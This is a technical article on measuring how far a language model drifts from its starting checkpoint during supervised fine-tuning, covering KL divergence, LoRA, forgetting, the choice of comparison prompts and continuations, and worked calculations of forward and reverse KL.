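# Measuring how far a fine-tuned language model drifts from its starting checkpoint during supervised fine-tuning

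## What drift is and why it is measured

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. These probabilities are its next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training.

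Most models are trained in several rounds. The first and largest, pretraining, uses huge amounts of general text. Later rounds fit the model to a job, such as following instructions or writing code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest of these, developers collect example responses and train the model to make them more probable. The model they begin from is the starting checkpoint, which may have had only pretraining or may already have learned to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Drift is any measured difference between the fine-tuned model and its starting checkpoint, whether or not the change is an improvement.

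### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 in this way on about 13,000 prompts, with responses written by contractors, as the first step towards a model named InstructGPT. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

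$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training loss is a sum over every token in the example responses, where each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and the loss is zero only if the model gives every token probability 1. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

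The SFT loss depends only on the examples and the current weights $\theta$. The starting checkpoint sets the initial weights $\Phi_0$, and training moves them to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, but no term in the loss penalizes a large $\Delta\Phi$. In practice, a low learning rate and a limited number of steps keep an SFT model near its starting checkpoint. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) describes the low learning rate as an indirect way of preserving what a network had learned before, which seems right. Ouyang and colleagues went through their data 16 times, although the loss on held-out examples was already getting worse after the first pass, because the extra passes improved human preference ratings. Neither held-out loss nor preference ratings measure the model's distance from GPT-3.

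SFT minimises a distance between the model and the training data, not between the model and its starting checkpoint. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of the training responses and the model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When many ways of answering would solve a task equally well, the loss still leads the model to the one used in the examples, however unlikely the starting checkpoint was to produce it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) conclude in *RL's Razor* that SFT can move a model arbitrarily far from its starting checkpoint.

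Many SFT runs leave the original weights untouched and train a small addition to them. This is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$, the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a constant. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of the largest GPT-3, has about 151 million entries; its rank-4 addition has about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so at step 0 the drift is exactly zero, and anyone who removes $BA$ later gets the starting checkpoint back, which is convenient for measurement. It is tempting to infer that a LoRA model cannot drift far. But the rank limits how many independent directions a matrix can change in, and puts no limit on the size of the change. Kalajdzievski (2024),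 in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained LoRA additions at ranks from 8 to 256 and found that the models still forgot.

### The KL penalty in preference training

The missing term is conspicuous because the next stage of training has usually had one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. The core of what Ouyang and colleagues maximised is

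$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

with responses $y$ sampled from the model in training. If that model has made a response ten times as probable as the SFT model did, the response loses $2.3\beta$ of its reward. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is a KL divergence.

RLHF typically includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, mainly because a reward model only approximates human judgement and unrestrained optimisation exploits its errors, rather than to protect old abilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives this reason. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adds the intuition that the reference model has a style worth staying close to. SFT has no reward model to exploit, which is probably why no such penalty became standard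 there.

The penalty in InstructGPT was based on distance from the SFT model, so any drift from GPT-3 during SFT went unpenalised. The penalty also wasn't enough to preserve GPT-3's abilities. Scores fell during RLHF on two reading-comprehension sets, on the sentence-completion set HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by adding a term that rewarded the model for giving high probability to pretraining text.

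By 2026 the penalty had become less common in reinforcement learning too. Lambert lists recent recipes that omit it, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3. These recipes often take their reward from a program that checks the answer, which is harder to exploit than a reward model. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set $\beta$ to zero. Meanwhile, some researchers have been adding explicit drift control to SFT. For example, *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes a moving intermediate target, with a theoretical guarantee on how far the model's distribution can shift at each iteration.

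### Where the idea comes from

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic interference: a neural network that had learned one task lost it when they trained the network on another. Around 2016 several groups tried to prevent this by adding terms to the loss. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) penalised each weight for moving away from its old value, using the term $\frac{\lambda}{2} F_i (\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i})^2$, where $F_i$ is larger for weights that mattered more to the old task $A$. When they used the same $F_i$ for every weight, the network retained much of the old task but could not properly learn the new one. Li and Hoiem constrained the network's outputs instead of its weights. They recorded the original network's label probabilities on the new task's images, then trained the network to keep reproducing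 them while it learned the new labels, so they needed no data from the old task. In the same year *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Jaques and colleagues, treated a trained sequence model as a prior and maximised reward minus the KL divergence from it. Lambert traces KL control in language models back to that work; Ziegler and colleagues brought it into RLHF for language models in 2019.

### Where drift can be read, and for what purpose

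Researchers can measure drift in the same places where they have tried to restrain a network. They can compare the two models' output probabilities on a set of texts, or compare their weights, which requires no texts. They can also compare activations, the intermediate vectors that a model computes for each token.

Measures of drift in weights, activations and behaviour can disagree. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that many configurations of weights give the same performance, so a model's weights may change somewhat while its behaviour stays much the same. Behaviour can also move differently from activations. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on mathematics and on code and tested them at intervals. On some measures, including sycophancy, a model got worse early and then partly recovered, while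 its activations kept moving away from the starting checkpoint.

People measure drift for two reasons. The first is to check that the model keeps its capabilities. A company that fine-tunes a general model on its own support tickets presumably still wants it to do arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how much capability is usually lost. Older work on continual learning reports severe losses, but in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 commonly used combinations of model and training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting.

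The second reason to measure drift is to preserve alignment from earlier training, such as refusing to help with crimes. Kalajdzievski gave 50 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B chat, a small Meta model from 2023, and checked the replies by hand. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 32. It refused 24 after fine-tuning on recent news articles, and 16 after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sample is small, but refusals fell in both cases even though neither dataset had been chosen to reduce them.

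In both cases, one should test directly for whatever one fears losing. Drift measures are still attractive because no set of tests covers everything the starting checkpoint could do, and comparing the fine-tuned model with that checkpoint doesn't require a list of right answers.

### Drift and forgetting

Forgetting is a fall in performance on something the starting checkpoint could do. Drift is broader, and some of it is intended, since a model with zero drift has learned nothing from its fine-tuning. A drift measurement alone therefore doesn't show that the model has got worse at anything.

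Elcock and colleagues, for example, scored their four models on 15 measures of alignment before and after SFT, giving 60 comparisons. The scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points, ignoring direction, and individual changes ranged from a 26-point fall to an 18.44-point rise. Of the 60 scores, 28 improved, 30 worsened and two stayed the same, so the average size of the changes does not show their direction.

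Methods that reduce drift can also reduce useful changes. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models, the average movement on a finer set of measures fell from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. But the penalty pulled the models back towards the starting checkpoint whether the original change had been harmful or useful, so some improvements shrank too.

Even a real fall in performance does not necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for code might answer a question about a US president and then carry on into code, which makes the answer hard for a scoring program to find. The model had become worse at producing the fact on request, and a few worked examples in the prompt eased the problem.

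### What a benchmark score can hide

Drift is not the same as damage, but it is worth measuring because a benchmark score can stay nearly the same while many of the model's answers change. In an older experiment, Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, using 200 weight updates, and tested it before and after on the harder portion of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions. (The paper's text calls ARC the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus", which is a different test, but its reference list has the right one.) Accuracy fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, yet the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as its starting checkpoint on only 67.2% of the questions.

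Some of the changed answers may have gone from one wrong option to another, so Kalajdzievski's interpretation that the model was succeeding or failing on a different 32.8% of the questions is too strong. The published figures only show that between 2.1% and about 17% of the questions went from right to wrong. The upper figure assumes that no answers changed from one wrong option to another, in which case about 15% of the questions went from wrong to right. The lower figure assumes that none went from wrong to right and that all the remaining changes were between wrong answers.

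Harmon and colleagues built their method around this problem. They count the items that go from right to wrong (forgetting) separately from those that go from wrong to right, since only the difference between the two shows up in an average. Their argument is that items of knowledge are not interchangeable: learning one president's name does not make up for losing another's. They also correct for lucky guesses. With $k$ options and accuracies $\bar{a}^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar{a}^{\text{post}}$, they estimate the share of items that pass from right to wrong by chance as

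$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\left(1-\bar{a}^{\text{post}}\right)$$

With Kalajdzievski's accuracies and four answer options, the correction is about 7% of the questions, a sizable part of the possible 17%. It assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A model that has changed only slightly will presumably repeat many of its old guesses, so subtracting 7% would be too much.

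These figures come from one small 2023 model, and there is no reason to expect the same ones from a current system. Kalajdzievski gives more general reasons why a benchmark score can miss changes in a model. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others. A starting checkpoint that scored badly has little room to score lower, so fine-tuning can change its answers while its score stays the same. The starting checkpoint may also have given little probability to the answer the benchmark counts as correct, in which case large shifts among the answers it did favour leave the score unchanged. Kalajdzievski scored the fine-tuned model against the starting checkpoint's predictions rather than the answer key, using a cross-entropy closely related to the KL divergence.

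## Choosing the starting checkpoint and the texts to compare on

A drift figure compares two models on a set of texts. Changing either model or the texts changes the figure, even for the same training run. A KL divergence of 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) could be alarming on one set of prompts and trivial on another, so anyone reporting it has to state which checkpoint and texts they used.

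### Which checkpoint to measure from

Drift in a fine-tuned chat model could reasonably be measured from its starting checkpoint, which is the instruction-tuned model, or from the pretrained model behind that checkpoint. Drift from the starting checkpoint is zero at step 0, which provides a simple test of the measuring code. The distance from the pretrained model is already above zero at step 0, and fine-tuning can increase or decrease it. If a run undoes some of the instruction tuning, the model moves away from its starting checkpoint and back towards the pretrained model. Someone who recorded only the distance from the pretrained model would see it shrink and might wrongly conclude that the run had changed the model little.

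Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found signs of such a reversion in benchmark scores. They trained four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on KUP, a set of 5,000 synthetic news passages that contradict the models' existing knowledge. They used the usual SFT training loss, but applied it to whole documents rather than to responses. On each of seven benchmarks, they measured how much a model's score rose from the pretrained to the instruction-tuned version, and how much it then dropped after fine-tuning. Across benchmarks, the correlation between gain and drop was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The large gains and most of the large drops were in instruction following, mathematics and code.

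| Model and benchmark | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After KUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following (IFEval) | 15.6 | 85.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 47.4 | 34.7 | 26.9 |

The BIG-Bench Hard scores are the best evidence that the models were reverting toward their pretrained behavior and not just getting worse. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on that benchmark by nine points, and training on unrelated news recovered most of the loss. But on MMLU-Pro, where post-training had also lowered the score, the same run lowered it further. Qwen2.5-7B ended below its pretrained score in mathematics, so reversion probably doesn't fully explain that result either.

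These correlations deserve some caution because each is based on only seven benchmarks. The gain and the loss both include the instruction-tuned model's score, so an error in that score creates some correlation, although it can't explain much when the gains are 20 points or more. All four correlations also come from training on KUP. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained the same models on BioASQ, a set of 3,226 biomedical documents, and the same calculation on those published scores gives roughly 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing on IFEval in that run, despite having gained 70 points there from post-training. BioASQ caused much less forgetting in general, so perhaps reversion is only visible when a run causes a lot of forgetting.

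All of this evidence is about scores, and a score can return to its old value without the model's distribution doing so. To check for reversion directly, one would measure the model's distance from both the starting checkpoint and the pretrained version throughout the run, using the distance between those two checkpoints as a scale. Plain prose is fairer than chat-formatted prompts for comparisons with the pretrained version. A pretrained model may never have seen the markers that separate chat turns, so on chat-formatted prompts part of its distance from any chat model will reflect the format.

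When developers fine-tune a model several times in a row, they have more checkpoints to choose from as the starting point. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks, one after another. After each stage, they compared the current model with the checkpoint saved at the end of every earlier task, using that task's own prompts. This makes sense if the concern is that the model will forget what it learned at each stage. A team that measures only from the previous checkpoint can find little drift at each stage even though the model ends up far from where it began.

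### Which prompts to use

A comparison text consists of a prompt and a continuation, and the choice of prompts matters more. Prompts from the training task are the easiest to get because the team already has them. They should be held out from training, because a measurement on training examples includes whatever the model has memorised. The set needn't be large. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025) estimated KL on 100 examples from an evaluation set. However, training-task prompts are where the developers wanted the model to change. A model that has learned to answer in a new format will show a large KL on them even if it has kept everything else, and the KL doesn't distinguish intended changes from damage. These prompts also can't reveal a change that appears only on other kinds of prompt.

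General text avoids the first of these problems. Shenfeld and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs to measure how much fine-tuning had altered a model's internal representations, because the paragraphs were unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks. The same paragraphs could be used to measure KL, with one pass through each model and no sampling. They would pick up broad shifts in how the model predicts ordinary language. They would probably miss changes in how it behaves as an assistant, such as ignoring a word limit or refusing a harmless request, because predicting an encyclopedia article doesn't involve responding to a request.

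For someone who fears forgetting, prompts from earlier tasks are the most direct choice, and there is a piece of mathematics behind this. Suppose the old model $p_A$ has fully learned an old task, in the sense that its predictions match the task's own distribution of answers. A new model $p_B$ then has a higher loss on that task by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_A}\left[-\log p_B(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_A}\left[-\log p_A(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p_B)$$

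averaged over the task's prompts $x$. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives this as an exact identity: if forgetting means a rise in cross-entropy loss on a fully learned task, forgetting and KL on that task are the same quantity. Real models have rarely learned a task so completely, and a rise in loss is not yet a fall in accuracy, but no comparable identity links KL on one task to loss on another. The same paper gives another reason for holding prompts out. Some of the extra loss on old training examples comes from lost memorisation, and it can go up while the loss on fresh examples of the old task goes down.

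The drawback of prior-task prompts is that someone has to choose them. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026), a method for selecting SFT data, makes that choice part of its definition of drift. The user supplies a small set of examples of the skill to be learned and a reference set of prompts that the model should keep answering as before. Drift is the KL divergence on the reference prompts alone, so a change on the target task doesn't count towards it unless the two sets overlap. A reference set takes much less work to assemble than a benchmark because it needs no answer key, but it protects only what someone thought to include.

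Safety prompts, such as requests that the starting checkpoint refuses, are a special kind of prior-task prompt. They need their own set because drift on a few hundred of them would be hard to see in an average over thousands of ordinary prompts. For the same reason, it is better to report drift separately for each set of prompts than to pool them.

### Can the new task stand in for the old ones?

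Shenfeld and colleagues think that measuring on prior tasks is infeasible, because a general-purpose model has too many of them to sample, perhaps an unlimited number. They also think it is unnecessary, because in their experiments the forward KL on the new task's prompts (averaged over the starting checkpoint's outputs) predicted how much the model forgot elsewhere. A developer can compute this KL during training without any old data. Shenfeld and colleagues concede that they can't explain why a shift on the new task should damage performance on the old ones.

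The claim about feasibility is weaker than it looks, because the benchmarks used to measure forgetting can also supply prompts for computing the KL. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested their rule on language models, they measured forgetting on six public benchmarks that stood for everything else. Prompts from those benchmarks would be an incomplete sample, but the measure of forgetting that the new-task KL is supposed to predict has the same limitation.

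Luo and colleagues argue that drift on the old tasks causes forgetting, so a KL measured on the new task is measured on the wrong texts. They consider an old task with prompts $x$ and a reward for each complete response, say 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\pi_0$ be the old model, $\pi$ the new one, and $B$ the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Forgetting is the difference between the two models' average rewards.

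For any single prompt, that difference is at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the models, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of responses. For example, if no set of responses has become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely, then the set of correct responses hasn't either. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)/2}$, where the KL is over whole responses. The resulting limit still holds when both the difference and the KL are averaged over the old task's prompts, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality).

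What remains is to get from whole responses to tokens. The logarithm inside the KL turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the KL over a whole response is the sum of the KLs between next-token distributions at each position, with the old model writing the text up to that position. If $H$ is the maximum length and $\bar{D}$ the average KL per position, the result is

$$\left|\text{reward}(\pi_0) - \text{reward}(\pi)\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

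The prompts and the text in $\bar{D}$ both come from the old task, and the bound does not include the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude that KL on the new task can control forgetting only when the old and new inputs are sufficiently close.

The bound is very loose. With rewards of 0 and 1, it rules nothing out once the KL over a whole response reaches 2 nats, or 0.004 nats per token for a 500-token response, because it then allows a drop of 100 points, the largest possible. Jung and colleagues get a more usable result from the same inequality. If the KL over responses on their reference prompts is $D$, the probability of any chosen set of bad responses rises by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average, which is 10 percentage points for $D = 0.02$. This result, too, holds only for prompts like those in the reference set.

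The argument shows that a small KL on the old task is enough to prevent forgetting on that task. It does not show that a large KL there causes forgetting, because a model can reword all its answers and still get them right. It also does not prove that KL on the new task is a bad predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues claim a correlation across training runs, while Luo and colleagues deny a guarantee, so they could both be right. The model uses the same weights for old and new tasks, so a run that changes its outputs a lot on the new task may usually change them a lot on the old ones too.

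A correlation of this kind could break down once developers start to penalise the quantity they had been observing. Experiments by Luo and colleagues provide a rough test of this. They trained models with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, with and without a penalty on KL over the new task's prompts. They conclude that the penalty made the models learn less and did not reliably help them retain more, but their published figures are more favourable to the penalty than this conclusion suggests. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalised version learned nearly as much and forgot less. Its average accuracy was 58.7% just after learning each task and 52.2% by the end of the sequence, compared with 59.3% and 48.5% without the penalty. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the penalised version also lost less (6.5 points against 11.6), but it had learned 7 points less and finished lower.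 These are reinforcement-learning runs on images and text, with KL averaged over the new model's responses rather than the old one's, so they are weak evidence about SFT either way.

For language models, Padmanabhan and colleagues computed per-token KL on the training text and correlated it with forgetting on IFEval and MATH-Hard. For two models trained on KUP, the correlations were all positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. On BioASQ, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation is based on six data points, and with so few, chance alone gives a correlation of 0.5 or more, in either direction, about three times in ten. These results are too weak to refute Shenfeld and colleagues, but they are a reason to hesitate before relying on the training text alone.

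If running a few hundred extra prompts is practical, it makes sense to measure drift on both new-task and prior-task prompts. If the two measurements disagree and the question is whether the model has forgotten something, the one from prior-task prompts is better evidence because it bears on the old task without any assumption about how the tasks are related.

### Who should write the continuations

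The program compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position in the text that follows each prompt, so whoever wrote that text determined which positions are compared.

The simplest texts to compare on are the responses in the fine-tuning dataset. They are fixed, so readings from different checkpoints and runs are directly comparable, and no sampling is needed. But another model often wrote them. In the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 wrote the worked solutions for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for science, while the model in training was a small Qwen. A few sentences into such a solution, the fine-tuned model and the starting checkpoint are being compared on text that the starting checkpoint would hardly ever have produced. This comparison is useful for checking whether the fine-tuned model has absorbed the examples, but less useful for checking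 whether its old behaviour survives.

The starting checkpoint should generate the texts used to measure changes in old behaviour. The calculation by Luo and colleagues requires this, since the text in $\bar{D}$ comes from the old model, and Jung and colleagues also sample the answers for their reference prompts from the starting checkpoint. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that forward KL computed token by token equals, in expectation, forward KL over whole responses when the starting checkpoint has generated the text. The responses must be sampled from the model's actual probabilities. Always taking the likeliest token, or sharpening the distribution with a low temperature, gives text from a somewhat different distribution, so the equality no longer holds exactly. A team needs to generate these responses only once and can reuse them for every later checkpoint.

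Text generated by the starting checkpoint can also stand in for old training data that is missing or restricted. *Forgetting in Language Models* shows this for training, not for measurement. A transformer with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in sequence (addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition). With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely. When the training mix included examples the model had generated for those tasks, it kept its accuracy in full. The generated examples looked just like the original training data, which is easy to achieve with a model trained only on a few narrow tasks. A large chat model is unlikely to produce a representative sample of everything it can do without prompts, so the prompts still have to be chosen.

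Text sampled from the starting checkpoint doesn't show new behaviour well. If the fine-tuned model has developed a habit that the starting checkpoint almost never had, such as ending each answer with a sales pitch, this text will contain few of the places where the habit shows. Text sampled from the fine-tuned model, known as on-policy text, will contain plenty, but it will no longer include behaviour that the model has lost. On-policy text also takes more compute, because each new checkpoint has to generate its own, and a rise in measured drift from one checkpoint to the next may come from the new text as much as from the new weights.

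A program can compute the KL between the two models in either order at any position, whichever model generated the preceding text. The forward KL over whole responses requires responses generated by the starting checkpoint and the forward order at each position. The reverse KL requires responses generated by the fine-tuned model and the reverse order. Other combinations are legitimate measurements, but they are not the KL between the two models' distributions over responses, and a report should not call them that.

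The table sets out which texts suit which question. All distances are from the starting checkpoint unless it states otherwise.

| Question | Prompts | Who writes the continuations | What the reading can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far has the model moved on the task it was taught? | Held-out prompts from the training task | The starting checkpoint; the dataset, to see whether the model has absorbed the examples | Changes on everything else |
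| Has it moved on abilities we can name? | Held-out prompts from those earlier tasks | The starting checkpoint | Abilities nobody listed |
| Has its handling of language shifted in general? | None: passages of general prose | The authors of the prose | Changes in how it behaves as an assistant |
| Has its response to dangerous requests changed? | Safety prompts in chat format | The starting checkpoint for lost refusals, the fine-tuned model for new kinds of answer | Kinds of request outside the set |
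| Has it picked up new habits? | A sample of the prompts that users will send | The fine-tuned model | Old behaviour that it has dropped |
| Is it reverting towards its pretrained version? | None: plain prose, with distances from both checkpoints | The authors of the prose | Reversion that shows only in chat |

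## Computing the KL divergence between the two models

Given two checkpoints and a set of comparison texts, the next step is to compare the models' next-token distributions at each position and combine the results into one number. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different numbers for the same pair of models.

### The divergence at one position

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting checkpoint and $\pi$ the fine-tuned model, and let both read the same text $s$. The forward KL at that position is

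$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{v} \pi_0(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(v \mid s)}{\pi(v \mid s)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Each term is the logarithm of how many times more probable the token was before fine-tuning, weighted by its old probability. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, swaps the two models, so the weights are the new probabilities. Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Dividing a figure in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits.

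Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and a user has just made a slightly risky request. The starting checkpoint begins its reply with "Sure" 70% of the time, "Well" 20% and "Sorry" 10%. Two fine-tuning runs produce models A and B.

| | Starting checkpoint | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.899 |
| "Well" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "Sorry" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.208 | 0.424 |
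| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.234 | 0.151 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.199 |

For model A, the forward KL is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.3917 - 0.1833 + 0 \approx 0.208$$

and the reverse KL is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = -0.2238 + 0.4581 + 0 \approx 0.234$$

The last row of the table is the total variation distance. At a single position, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For model A this is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3$, so 30% of the probability has moved from one token to another. Total variation is the same whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds 1.

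Model A has moved further than model B by total variation, but model B has twice the forward KL. This is because KL depends on probability ratios, and "Sorry" has become a hundred times less probable in model B, although its probability fell by only 9.9 percentage points. This sensitivity to rare tokens can be a problem. Lambert describes DPPO, a 2026 reinforcement-learning method that uses an estimate of total variation because probability ratios become very large for improbable tokens. But the sensitivity can be useful to someone who cares about rare behaviour, such as occasional refusals.

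### What each direction is sensitive to

Forward KL is large when the fine-tuned model has nearly stopped doing something that the starting checkpoint did fairly often. In model B, the "Sorry" token alone contributes $0.1 \ln 100 = 0.461$ to the forward KL, which is more than the total because the other two terms sum to a slightly negative number. The same token contributes only −0.005 to the reverse KL, where its weight is model B's probability of producing it, 0.001. Although almost all the refusals have gone, the reverse KL comes mainly from "Sure" having become more common.

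If the roles are reversed, so that the starting checkpoint has model B's probabilities and fine-tuning raises "Sorry" from 0.1% to 10%, the two KL values swap. The reverse KL is now 0.424 and the forward KL 0.151, because the starting checkpoint gives very little probability to the token that has become common. Forward KL is therefore better for detecting lost behaviour, and reverse KL for detecting new behaviour. Computing both at each position takes almost no extra compute, but measuring them over whole responses requires different texts for each. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL, measured on their new-task prompts, predicted forgetting slightly better than reverse KL.

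The name "forward KL" causes some confusion because people also say that SFT minimises forward KL, meaning the divergence from the training data to the model. If every training example for the prompt above began with "Well", that divergence would be $-\ln 0.2 = 1.609$ nats at the starting checkpoint and $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ nats at model A. Training would have lowered it by 0.916 nats while raising the drift, which is the forward KL between the two models, from 0 to 0.208 nats.

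Lambert uses the common terms "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. These describe the effect of training a model to minimise each one. A model trained on forward KL has to give some probability to every output that its target does, whereas one trained on reverse KL can concentrate on a few of the target's most probable outputs. Here the KL is only measured, not minimised, so the terms are a fair guide to which changes each direction penalises heavily, but they don't describe how an SFT run will behave relative to its starting checkpoint.

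### From one position to a whole response

The KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses has the same form as before, with responses $y$ in place of tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

We can't compute this sum directly because it runs over infinitely many strings, and there is no known way to find its exact value for neural language models (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

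The chain rule, which the bound on forgetting in the previous section already used, makes the problem manageable. It turns the KL over whole responses into a sum of one-position KLs, averaged over responses that $\pi_0$ has written:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

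The response-level KL can be estimated by sampling responses from the starting checkpoint, adding up the one-position KLs in each response, and averaging the totals. The reverse KL is estimated the same way, using responses from the fine-tuned model. Each total includes the position of the end marker, where much of the change may appear if the fine-tuned model has learned to stop earlier.

Papers report both per-response and per-token figures, and often call both "KL". An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response. A typical response from the starting checkpoint is then about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less probable under the fine-tuned model. Per-response figures grow with length, so they are hard to compare between a task with one-line answers and one with long derivations. Per-token figures are easier to compare across tasks, but they don't measure the total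 difference over a whole response.

Even a per-token KL is ambiguous, and can't be reproduced, unless the averaging rule is stated. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total KL of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a total of 9. Pooling all the tokens gives 19/1000, or 0.019 nats per token. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.055, nearly three times as much. Pooling gives long responses more weight, which may or may not be desirable.

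### Running the calculation

The full calculation needs access to both models' output scores. It goes as follows.

1. Convert each prompt and continuation into tokens once, chat markers included, and feed the identical sequence to both models. Switch off dropout and anything else that makes the outputs random.
2. At each position, take the raw scores (logits) for the whole vocabulary and convert them to log-probabilities with a log-softmax, preferably in 32-bit arithmetic. Computing probabilities first and taking logarithms afterwards can turn very small probabilities into zeros.
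3. With $a_v$ the log-probability of token $v$ in the starting checkpoint and $b_v$ its log-probability in the fine-tuned model, compute $\sum_v e^{a_v}(a_v - b_v)$ for the forward KL and $\sum_v e^{b_v}(b_v - a_v)$ for the reverse.
4. Drop the positions that predict prompt tokens, and keep every position that predicts a response token or the end marker.
5. Sum over each response for a per-response figure, or average over tokens for a per-token one, and then average over the set.

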